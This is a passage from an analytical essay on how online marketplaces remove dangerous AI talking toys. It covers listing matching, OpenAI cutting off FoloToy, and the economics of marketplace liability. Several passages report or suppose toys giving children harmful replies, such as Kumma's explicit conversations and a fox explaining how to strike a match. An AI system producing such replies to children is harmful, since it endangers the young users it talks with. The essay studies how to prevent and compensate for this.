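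The reviewer then has to identify the product. A regulator can identify an ordinary toy very precisely. CCPC's *Product Safety Information Notice on ABirdon Baby Shake Rattle Toy* (2026), which the Irish consumer regulator published in July, gave the brand, the model number and two Amazon product codes, although only about three of the rattles were in the country. Similar details would identify the plush fox but not the instructions on the toymaker's server. The toymaker may also be hard to find. In the EU sweep, 48% of the listings lacked some or all of the required manufacturer details, and a few named a responsible company in the EU that did not exist or had never heard of the product.

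Withdrawing the offer is the easiest step. eBay has a portal through which 165 authorities can take listings down themselves, and it removed 21,152 listings that way in 2025, according to eBay's *Global Transparency Report 2025* (2026). But on Amazon, several sellers can share one product page. If the marketplace withdraws only the Hong Kong firm's offer, the page may then show another seller's fox. The marketplace therefore has to search for other offers of the same toy, and removals seem to fail most often at this step.

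Finally, someone has to warn the people who already own the product. In 2022 U.S. PIRG bought more than 30 recalled toys online as a test. eBay sent it one recall notice, and none of the other sellers warned it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dangerous, recalled toys can still be found online* (2022). More than two weeks after the bunny's listing was first removed, the Fairplay coalition was still asking Amazon and eBay to warn past buyers of AI toys.

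### How often banned goods are still on sale

Nobody has published figures on how often AI toys return to sale after being removed, but several organisations have searched online for ordinary goods that were already banned or recalled. The largest international search took place in October 2021 and involved 21 countries. OECD's *Online product safety sweep report* describes the search, and OECD's *Put product safety first* gives its main result. The European Commission has 2025 figures from software that searches websites for products in Safety Gate, its public list of dangerous goods (*Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026).

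| Check | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2021 | 1,196 products | 1,044 banned or recalled products (87%) on sale |
| U.S. PIRG Education Fund, 2022 | 16 recently recalled toys | Researchers could buy half of them |
| European Commission sweep, 2025 | 1,741 offers of childcare products | 16 offers of products already in Safety Gate; 10 reappearances after removal |
| Murray and colleagues, 2025 | Three recalled toys | Researchers bought all three in under half an hour |
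| European Commission search software, 2025 | Over 1.6 million websites | More than 20,800 products already in Safety Gate |

These percentages can't be compared directly because the OECD and PIRG searched for products they knew to be banned, while the EU authorities looked at a whole category. The results also mix goods that were removed and reappeared with goods that were never removed. Only the ten reappearances in the EU sweep clearly followed a removal, and there may have been more after the authorities stopped looking. PIRG's 2025 purchases are limited evidence about marketplaces because only one of the three came through eBay, and the other two came from small online shops.

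Still, many of these failures were easy to avoid. Murray and colleagues write that the sellers of the recalled toys they have bought over the years did not use clever misspellings to disguise them, and that the recalls were months or years old. As recently as March 2025, one company was still emailing PIRG when someone listed a stuffed animal recalled in 2022, so it could have blocked those listings.

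eBay reports better results for its own site. It states that it blocked 98.2% of prohibited listings before they appeared, and that its software stopped 21 million listings of potentially unsafe products in 2025. But eBay can only count the prohibited listings it eventually noticed, so the percentage leaves out any that nobody reported or detected. Users' reports led it to remove another 1.6 million listings that year.

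### Matching by code, picture and words

Product codes are the simplest thing to match. Most retail goods have a barcode number, and Amazon gives each product page its own ten-character code. A computer compares the codes in a new listing with those of banned products and blocks exact matches. This rarely blocks a product that isn't banned, but a seller can get around it with a new barcode. The Irish rattle already had two Amazon codes for one model.

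Image matching can find a listing whose codes have changed. One common method shrinks each photograph to a grey grid nine squares wide and eight high, then records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right, which gives 64 yes-or-no answers. Two copies of the same photograph usually differ in only a few answers, even if one is smaller or blurrier, while unrelated photographs differ in about half. A new photograph of the fox from another side would probably not match. A neural network trained to recognise objects could match it, but would also pick out plush foxes with no electronics.

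Text matching compares titles and descriptions, giving more weight to unusual words such as a brand name. It would connect "Rusty the AI Fox" with "Talking Rusty Fox for Kids", but not with "Smart Bedtime Story Friend".

A product listed with a different name, barcode and photographs can get past all three methods, even if the seller isn't trying to evade them. The toymaker in Shenzhen could sell the same unbranded fox to five trading firms, each of which chooses its own name and takes its own pictures. If the marketplace bans one firm's listing, the other four may never hear about it. Something like this may have happened with the British bunny, since nobody has shown that the second seller was connected to the first.

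Looser matching would catch more of the renamed foxes but also more toys that aren't banned. Suppose a marketplace has 500 listings for plush foxes and five of them are the banned fox under new names. Software that finds 80% of the banned foxes and wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag four banned foxes and about ten ordinary ones. An employee could check those 14 listings in an hour or so. If the software removed them automatically, most of the affected sellers would have done nothing wrong.

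All of these methods also need a list of banned products to match against. eBay told the American road safety regulator that it relies mainly on industry and regulators to learn which products are defective or recalled. An AI toy that no regulator has recalled isn't on any official list, so the marketplace has to keep its own.

### One listing, several models

Even if a marketplace matches listings perfectly, it may miss some dangerous toys, because two foxes bought from the same page can behave differently. The toymaker might run older foxes on one model and newer ones on another, or try a cheaper model on a tenth of its customers. Some toys also let the owner choose the model. Testing one fox therefore doesn't show that every fox sold through the listing is safe.

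Matching also misses a rabbit and a bear that share the fox's server and instructions, because they look nothing like it.

The companion app is a better clue, because it connects to the toymaker's server. If a marketplace asked sellers of talking toys for the name of the app and the address of the server, it could find the rabbit and the bear as soon as it banned the fox. A toymaker could publish its app under a new name and move to a new address, but that is more work than retitling a listing. Testers could check the sellers' answers by buying a toy, pairing it with a phone and recording where its data went.

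### What happened when OpenAI cut off FoloToy

Companies other than the marketplace can act on an AI toy wherever it was sold. For example, after PIRG reported on Kumma's explicit conversations on 13 November 2025, FoloToy's chief executive told CNN that the company was withdrawing its whole range of AI toys for a safety audit (*Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended*), and OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models.

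AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* confirmed that people could buy the bear again about a week later, but Landymore could not establish whether OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access. R.J. Cross of PIRG said a week seemed "on the short side" for a safety review. Kumma did much better in PIRG's tests a year later, so the pressure may have worked, although it's impossible to separate the effect of OpenAI's decision from that of the bad publicity.

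Cutting off one customer did not affect similar toys. Landymore found in *Amazon Still Selling Multiple OpenAI-Powered Teddy Bears* that other bears said to use OpenAI's models were still on Amazon the following week. The cutoff might not have stopped every Kumma from working either, because owners could already switch the bear to a model from Mistral. A toymaker that loses one developer can also sign up with another.

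### Toys that are already in homes

| Action | Effect on new sales | Effect on foxes already in homes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace removes the listing | Stops them on that site | None | Another seller or site can offer the fox |
| App store removes the companion app | New foxes cannot be set up | Usually none at first | The toymaker can publish the app again under another name |
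| Model developer closes the account | None directly | The fox stops talking, unless the toymaker has another model | The toymaker can switch developers |
| Toymaker changes its server | None | The fox improves or stops talking at once | Outsiders cannot easily check the change |

The toymaker's own update is the best remedy if the toymaker is competent and honest, because it can fix the fault without taking the toy away. If the toymaker doesn't respond, closing its account with the model developer is the only other action in the table likely to protect the boy in Ohio that day.

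If the bunny needs an app, removing that app would have been a good response when the toy returned to sale, because the second seller's customers could not have set it up. But removal also prevents the toymaker from sending fixes through the app store. If the fix is in the app itself, the store should block new downloads but still let existing users update.

Switching a product off can do harm too. In December 2024 Embodied, the maker of an $800 children's robot called Moxie, told owners it was closing and the robots would soon stop working because they depended on its servers. Parents had to explain this to children who regarded the robot as a friend. For other products the harm could be physical. Suppose an elderly man's talking speaker reminds him to take his heart tablets but occasionally gives bad medical advice. If the model developer closes the account overnight, he may lose the reminders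 as well.

The maker of such a speaker could avoid this by keeping the reminders separate from the language model, so that it could turn off open conversation and leave the reminders on. A marketplace could require this before approving products that people depend on. The developer could also give a few weeks' notice if the danger was minor. Neither reason for delay applies to a toy fox that explains how to light a match, because children don't depend on the toy and the danger isn't minor.

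### Wrongful removals

Honest sellers also lose listings. In *Product Safety Request*, a post on Amazon's seller forum, a company that makes educational games complained that Amazon had mistaken its paper card game for a pacifier. The game had been off sale for two weeks, even though the company had resubmitted its safety documents. In *Amazon removed the baby blanket from the list*, another seller wrote that Amazon had removed the listing for a blanket that looks like a toy when folded because it lacked toy documents. In *Listing Removed due to Radio Frequency restriction*, a third said they kept getting automated requests for a radio licence number for a device that does not transmit radio signals, and asked for a person to review the case.

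These are the sellers' own accounts, and we can't tell from them how common such mistakes are. eBay says it offers appeals but gives no figures for them. Amazon's *Data access contact information*, a page for researchers, lists complaints and reversed decisions among the data Amazon holds for its EU store, but doesn't include the numbers. If 1% of the 21 million listings that eBay's software blocked were safe, that would be 210,000 mistakes a year. Published reversals would still undercount the mistakes, because some sellers give up without appealing.

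A wrongful suspension costs the seller more the longer it lasts. Suppose a seller makes $8 on each fox and sells ten a day. A two-week suspension costs the seller $1,120. If the 140 foxes sold in that time were dangerous, they would cause about $5,100 of harm in a year, on the invented figures used earlier. Suspending sales is then worthwhile if the complaint has more than about an 18% chance of being right (1,120 ÷ (1,120 + 5,100)). A recording of the fox explaining how to strike a match easily meets that standard, but an anonymous complaint from a rival seller may not.

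So a marketplace can reasonably suspend a listing before investigating, provided it investigates quickly. It should send the seller the recording or transcript, since an honest toymaker can't work out what to fix from the words "unsafe product". It should also keep the listing's reviews and search ranking, so that the seller of a cleared toy doesn't have to rebuild them. The Digital Services Act already requires most online platforms in the EU to give reasons for a removal and offer a free appeal, and they can't leave the appeal decision entirely to software. That last rule would have helped the seller who kept getting automated replies.

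Sellers who lose an appeal have few other options. According to a copy of Amazon's *Mediation Policy*, they can ask for mediation only if their registered place of business is in the EU or the UK and they appealed within six months of the original decision, so the Hong Kong firm would not qualify. For an AI toy, an independent retest would be more useful than mediation because the dispute is about what the toy says. The toymaker could pay for the test, and the marketplace could reimburse it if the complaint was wrong.

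## Who should bear the cost

Where the law does not hold marketplaces liable, an injured family bears any losses that the toymaker and the seller cannot cover. Making the marketplace pay would help that family, but economists who write about liability also ask whether it would prevent enough accidents to justify its cost, including the cost of tests and refunds.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to put the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

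The law professor Catherine Sharkey, in *Holding Amazon Liable as a Seller of Defective Goods*, gives that role to Amazon. Amazon screens sellers with automated tools, which it says blocked three billion items in 2018. It also receives reports of defects and can insure against claims. Sharkey's other reasons, such as Amazon's power to press sellers for safer goods, are close to those of the California courts. She argued in *Products Liability in the Digital Age* (2022) that judges relied on the same idea of prevention when they adapted liability law to cars and mass-produced goods.

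For a talking toy, though, the cheapest cost avoider is the toymaker, because it can add a filter on its own server and the marketplace cannot. Sharkey's argument still applies if the toymaker ignores court judgments, because the marketplace may then be the cheapest cost avoider among the companies that a court can make pay. The marketplace would prevent accidents mostly by refusing to list the toy until the toymaker acts.

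### A toymaker with $50,000

Suppose a company with $50,000 in assets makes a talking toy and sells 20,000 of them at $20 each on a marketplace that takes a 15% commission. Each toy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $5 million of harm, for instance by leading a child to start a house fire. The expected harm is 20,000 × 0.000001 × $5,000,000 = $100,000, or $5 a toy.

A $10,000 test, roughly what the earlier estimates suggest for a toy's first year, would halve the risk by finding faults that the company could fix. The test would prevent $50,000 of harm on average, so it is well worth doing. But the company can lose at most the $50,000 it has. With about a 2% chance of an accident, it expects to pay $1,000, and the test would save it only $500, so it skips the test.

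Lawyers call the toymaker judgment-proof because it cannot pay what a court might order. If the marketplace has to pay the other $4.95 million, the test saves it about $49,500, so it will pay for the test or insist that the toymaker does.

With only 1,000 toys, the test costs $10,000 but prevents only $2,500 of harm, so it is not worth running. The marketplace would earn $3,000 in commission and expect to pay $4,950 in claims, so it delists the toy instead. On these figures, the test pays for itself at about 4,000 toys.

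The example assumes that every injured family sues. If only one in ten did, the test for the 20,000 toys would save the marketplace just $4,950, so it too would skip the test. Lawsuits over AI toys could easily be that rare, because a parent who never heard the toy mention matches may think the child found the idea alone. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025), a review of the economic research, suggests damages above the actual harm when many victims do not sue.

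### When full liability is too much

A marketplace often can't tell which toymakers are careless. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier 2024, published in an economics journal in 2025) presents a mathematical model of this problem. In the version for retail marketplaces, careless sellers have lower production costs than careful ones but cause more accidents, and their sales do more harm than good. The marketplace charges sellers a fee on each sale and can pay for audits, which catch some of the careless sellers. Buyers may take only part of the risk into account.

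The result depends on how much the sellers can pay:

- If sellers can pay for all the harm they cause, their own liability deters the careless ones, and the marketplace does not need to be liable.
- If sellers can pay a fair amount, careless ones earn less per sale than careful ones, so a higher fee drives them out. Liability can give the marketplace a reason to charge that fee.
- If sellers can pay very little, careless ones earn more per sale, and a higher fee would drive out the careful ones first. The marketplace has to rely on audits, and without liability it may do too few.

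Full liability can lead to too many audits. Suppose a careless maker's toy is worth $8 more to parents than it costs to make, but carries $10 of expected harm. A careful maker spends another $2 on a filter, which reduces that gain to $6 and the expected harm to $1. Neither maker has any assets, and parents ignore the risk. The marketplace charges $6 a toy, the most that careful makers can afford.

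Each careless toy leaves society $2 worse off ($10 − $8). A fully liable marketplace loses $4 on it ($10 − $6), because it does not count the careless maker's $2 profit. It would therefore spend up to $4 to prevent $2 of net harm. If it were liable for only 80% of the harm, or $8 a toy, it would lose $2, the same as society.

For sellers with no assets and audits that buyers can observe, Hua and Spier's formula for the best level of liability per accident simplifies to:

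*L* = *d* − *k* / (*θ*(1 − *δ*))

Here *d* is the harm, *k* is what a careless maker saves on each toy, *θ* is the chance that a careless toy causes the harm, and *δ* is the share of the risk that parents take into account. With *d* at $5 million, *k* at $2 and *θ* at two in a million, *L* is $4 million if parents ignore the risk and $3 million if they take half of it into account. *L* falls to zero once they take 80% into account, because they would then pay noticeably less for toys on a badly policed marketplace, which would give the marketplace enough reason to audit without liability.

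But parents can't observe these audits. Amazon, for example, has not disclosed what it requires of AI toys. Hua and Spier show that some liability can be useful when audits are hidden, even if buyers understand the risk perfectly.

No court could reliably fill in this formula for a real toy. Paying 80% would also leave an injured child $1 million short. We think the model is a good reason to doubt that more liability is always better, but we would not use it to calculate damages.

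### Over-removal and small sellers

Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warn that platforms will remove too much if they are liable, though these groups are mainly concerned with speech. The law firm Jaburg Wilk makes a related complaint about goods in *How Amazon's Liability for Third Party Products Will Harm Amazon Sellers*, writing that the *Oberdorf* ruling had "onerous implications" for sellers. There is some evidence for the worry. Spier and Van Loo note that after Congress exposed websites to lawsuits over sex trafficking in 2018, some removed lawful sexual content along with unlawful content.

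The same thing could happen to a product, such as the toy in the 1,000-toy example. Suppose parents value each toy at $4 more than its price and the seller makes $3 on it. With the marketplace's $3 commission, each sale produces $10 of benefit and $5 of expected harm. Delisting the toy makes people worse off overall, but the marketplace does it because it compares only its $3 commission with its $4.95 expected cost.

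The marketplace could instead cover its expected liability by charging this seller $2 more per toy, which would still leave the seller $1. So over-removal is most likely when a marketplace charges every seller in a category the same commission, or when a seller's margin is too small to cover a surcharge.

Spier and Van Loo reply that marketplaces have a financial reason not to remove too many products, because they earn commissions on sales. This reply is weak for small sellers, because dropping 1,000 toys costs the marketplace only $3,000. Their other suggestions, notice and an appeal before removal or a negligence rule, are better. A marketplace would not be negligent for skipping a $10,000 test that prevents $2,500 of harm, so it could keep the small seller's toy on sale.

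Hua and Spier find that the best level of liability may be higher when audits sometimes block careful sellers, because the marketplace loses a fee with each mistake and becomes reluctant to audit. But in their model, when sellers can pay very little in damages, the marketplace's fee already takes all of a careful seller's profit, so a seller blocked by mistake has no profit to lose. A real toymaker that lost its listing by mistake would have much more to lose.

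### Innovation

ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, opposed a California bill that would have made online marketplaces strictly liable, as shops are. It argued that marketplaces connect buyers with sellers and do not sell the goods themselves. Others fear that liability would discourage new products and services.

The evidence on how liability affects innovation is mixed. Spier and Van Loo cite a 1993 study of manufacturers in which research spending rose with liability when liability was low or moderate, and fell when it was high. In another study, American states that capped damages for pain and suffering had fewer new patents for medical devices. But in the 1980s, many makers of child car seats left the market during a wave of lawsuits. *Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2026) finds that platform liability can either encourage or hinder innovation,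 and that when it hinders it, buyers lose as well. The paper models innovators and imitators, so it applies more to counterfeit toys than to dangerous ones.

### Higher prices and legal costs

Amazon argued in *Bolger* that shoppers would end up paying for its liability, and they largely would. If the marketplace passed on the $10,000 cost of the test and its remaining $49,500 in expected claims, the price of each of the 20,000 toys would rise by about $3. Without liability, families would bear an average of $4.95 per toy in uncompensated harm, so on these figures liability looks like a good deal for buyers.

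Liability looks worse once we include lawyers. Spier and Van Loo report that injured people typically receive less than half of what defendants pay, so each dollar of compensation comes with about a dollar of other costs. In the example, the test costs $10,000 and reduces the expected harm to $50,000, but compensating families for that harm costs another $50,000. The total is $110,000, more than the original $100,000 of harm, and the price increase would be about $5.50.

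Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, two scholars of law and economics, make a broader version of this objection. They argue that for widely sold products, market pressure and safety regulation often give companies enough incentive, so lawsuits add more cost than safety. Amazon's lawyers have cited them repeatedly. Spier and Van Loo doubt that Polinsky and Shavell's assumptions fit digital platforms, and accept that liability is more useful where regulation is lax, as it is for what toys say.

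The $110,000 is also calculated as if every dollar mattered equally. A parent will barely notice an extra $5.50, but few families could cope with a $5 million loss. One large claim may also cost less to resolve, per dollar, than many small ones. Still, the legal costs are a good reason to keep minor claims out of court and to look for rules that lead to testing without many lawsuits.

### An advantage for the largest marketplaces

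A large marketplace can spread the cost of testing staff and insurance over far more sales than a small one. In an August 2020 blog post that Sharkey cites, Amazon said it was ready to support a California liability bill if the bill held all stores to the same standards. Amazon may have wanted equal treatment, but it could also expect to handle liability more easily than smaller rivals.

Spier and Van Loo say that industry often raises this objection. They cite a study of the United States between 1967 and 1980, which found that rising liability risk increased the number of small companies by roughly 20%. We find this less reassuring than they do. The study covered hazardous production, not marketplaces, and small firms may have moved into dangerous work partly because, like the toymaker with $50,000, they had little to lose in a lawsuit.

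Shared testing is a better answer. If a toy is sold on five marketplaces, one laboratory can test it once and send all five the result. A small marketplace would then mainly have to confirm that the result applies to the toy it lists.

### Five ways to divide the cost

Lawmakers have options besides full liability and no liability. The table applies five liability designs to the same toymaker with $50,000 and excludes any liability of the model developer.

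| Design | Does the marketplace get the 20,000 toys tested? | What happens to the 1,000 toys? | What can a family with a $5 million loss collect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marketplace liability | No | Stay on sale untested | $50,000 |
| Liability only when the seller cannot be reached | Only if it expects the seller to disappear | Stay on sale if the seller seems reachable | $50,000 if the seller answers, $5 million if not |
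| Liability after notice | Only after a warning | Stay on sale until a warning | $50,000 for toys sold before the warning, $5 million for later ones |
| Full seller liability | Yes | Removed, or a higher fee | $5 million |
| Protection in return for specified checks | Yes | Removed or a higher fee, unless a cheaper check is enough | $50,000 if the marketplace did the checks |

**No liability** is roughly the Texas position on strict liability. It avoids nearly all the legal costs and nearly all the testing. It may be getting harder to rely on. *Platform Liability Is Expanding* (Etemad and Kilger, 2026) finds that American courts are increasingly willing to let claims proceed when a platform played a significant role in the sale.

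**Making the platform liable only when the seller cannot be reached** resembles parts of European law. Its weakness is that a seller who can be reached may still have only $50,000, so the rule would work better if it also applied when the seller cannot pay. Spier and Van Loo favour a similar arrangement, in which the wrongdoer pays first and the platform covers the rest.

**Liability after notice** suits dangers that a marketplace would struggle to find on its own. But someone has to find them first, and the marketplace has little reason to look.

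**Full seller liability**, which is close to California's approach, gives the family one defendant that can pay. Sharkey's argument supports it. Full seller liability also leads to the most lawsuits, though each is simpler than a negligence case.

**Protection in return for checks** is the cheapest design in the example. The marketplace pays $10,000 for the test, $50,000 of expected harm remains, and there are few lawsuits, for a total of about $60,000. Families bear almost all of the remaining harm. The design also requires that marketplaces face real liability without the protection. *Decorative Safe Harbors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that when courts narrow copyright liability, a law that offers protection from it becomes decorative. A Texas marketplace that is not liable as a seller would similarly gain little from protection in return for checks.

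Any of these rules will backfire if a marketplace can escape it by doing less to supervise its sellers. *Marketplace for AI Models* (2020) noted that a marketplace could minimise its liability by not strictly controlling its sellers. Spier and Van Loo argue that courts should therefore consider what a platform can do rather than what it has done so far.

The designs give different results for the toy fox. The boy in Ohio got his fox in October, before the marketplace received a warning on 1 November. The Hong Kong firm has closed and the toymaker ignores letters, so his family gets nothing if the marketplace has no liability. The marketplace would have to pay under a rule about unreachable sellers or under full seller liability. A notice rule that counts from the date of sale would cover the girl in Seattle but not the boy. Under a rule that rewards checks, both families could get nothing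 if the marketplace had tested the fox in September and the toymaker changed the model in November. A marketplace's protection from liability for AI products should therefore depend on repeat tests as well as the first one.

For serious physical injuries, we think the marketplace should pay whatever the toymaker and the seller do not, even if it did every check. A toy can pass every test and still give a harmful reply, and the marketplace can spread the loss, which one family can't. Good checks should still protect the marketplace from punitive damages. Smaller claims could go through a refund scheme or a fixed payment, so that legal costs don't use up the compensation.

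### Insurance and the model developer

If marketplaces pay, toymakers might take less care. This effect would be small for the toymaker in the example, because the test was already worth only $500 to it. The marketplace can restore some of the incentive to take care by holding back part of the seller's income for a few months or by requiring insurance.

The toymaker's incentive to run the test depends on how much insurance it carries. A $5 million policy on the 20,000 toys would have to cost about $100,000 without the test and $50,000 with it, before the insurer's own costs, so the toymaker would have good reason to pay $10,000 for the test. With a $1 million policy, the test would reduce the premium by only about $10,000, so the toymaker would have no clear reason to do it. Since 2021 Amazon has required sellers with more than $10,000 of sales in a month to carry at least $1 million of cover,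 which is too little to encourage the test.

Insurers may not want to cover talking AI toys, because they have few records of accidents involving them and one bad model update could affect toys from dozens of makers at once. Since January 2026, American insurers have also had standard wording they can add to business liability policies to exclude generative AI. A marketplace that asks only for proof of insurance could therefore accept a policy that covers harm caused by a toy's battery but not by what the toy says.

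Recovering money from the model developer would also help, because a developer can correct a weakness in every toy that uses its model, which no single toymaker or marketplace can do. If a court found the developer 30% responsible for a $5 million injury, the marketplace could recover $1.5 million, and the developer would have a reason to find out which of its customers make toys.

The marketplace would have difficulty getting that money under current American law. It might have to satisfy a component-maker rule like the one in *Garcia*, and it would probably need the toymaker's logs to do so.

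A marketplace could try to settle who pays through a contract. Before listing a talking toy, it could require the developer of the toy's AI model to agree in writing that children may use the toy and to pay a stated share of any claims. Some developers would refuse, and others would charge toymakers more. The toy would then cost more or stay off the market, but the toymaker would learn before the first sale whether the company that knows the model best is willing to accept some liability for it.
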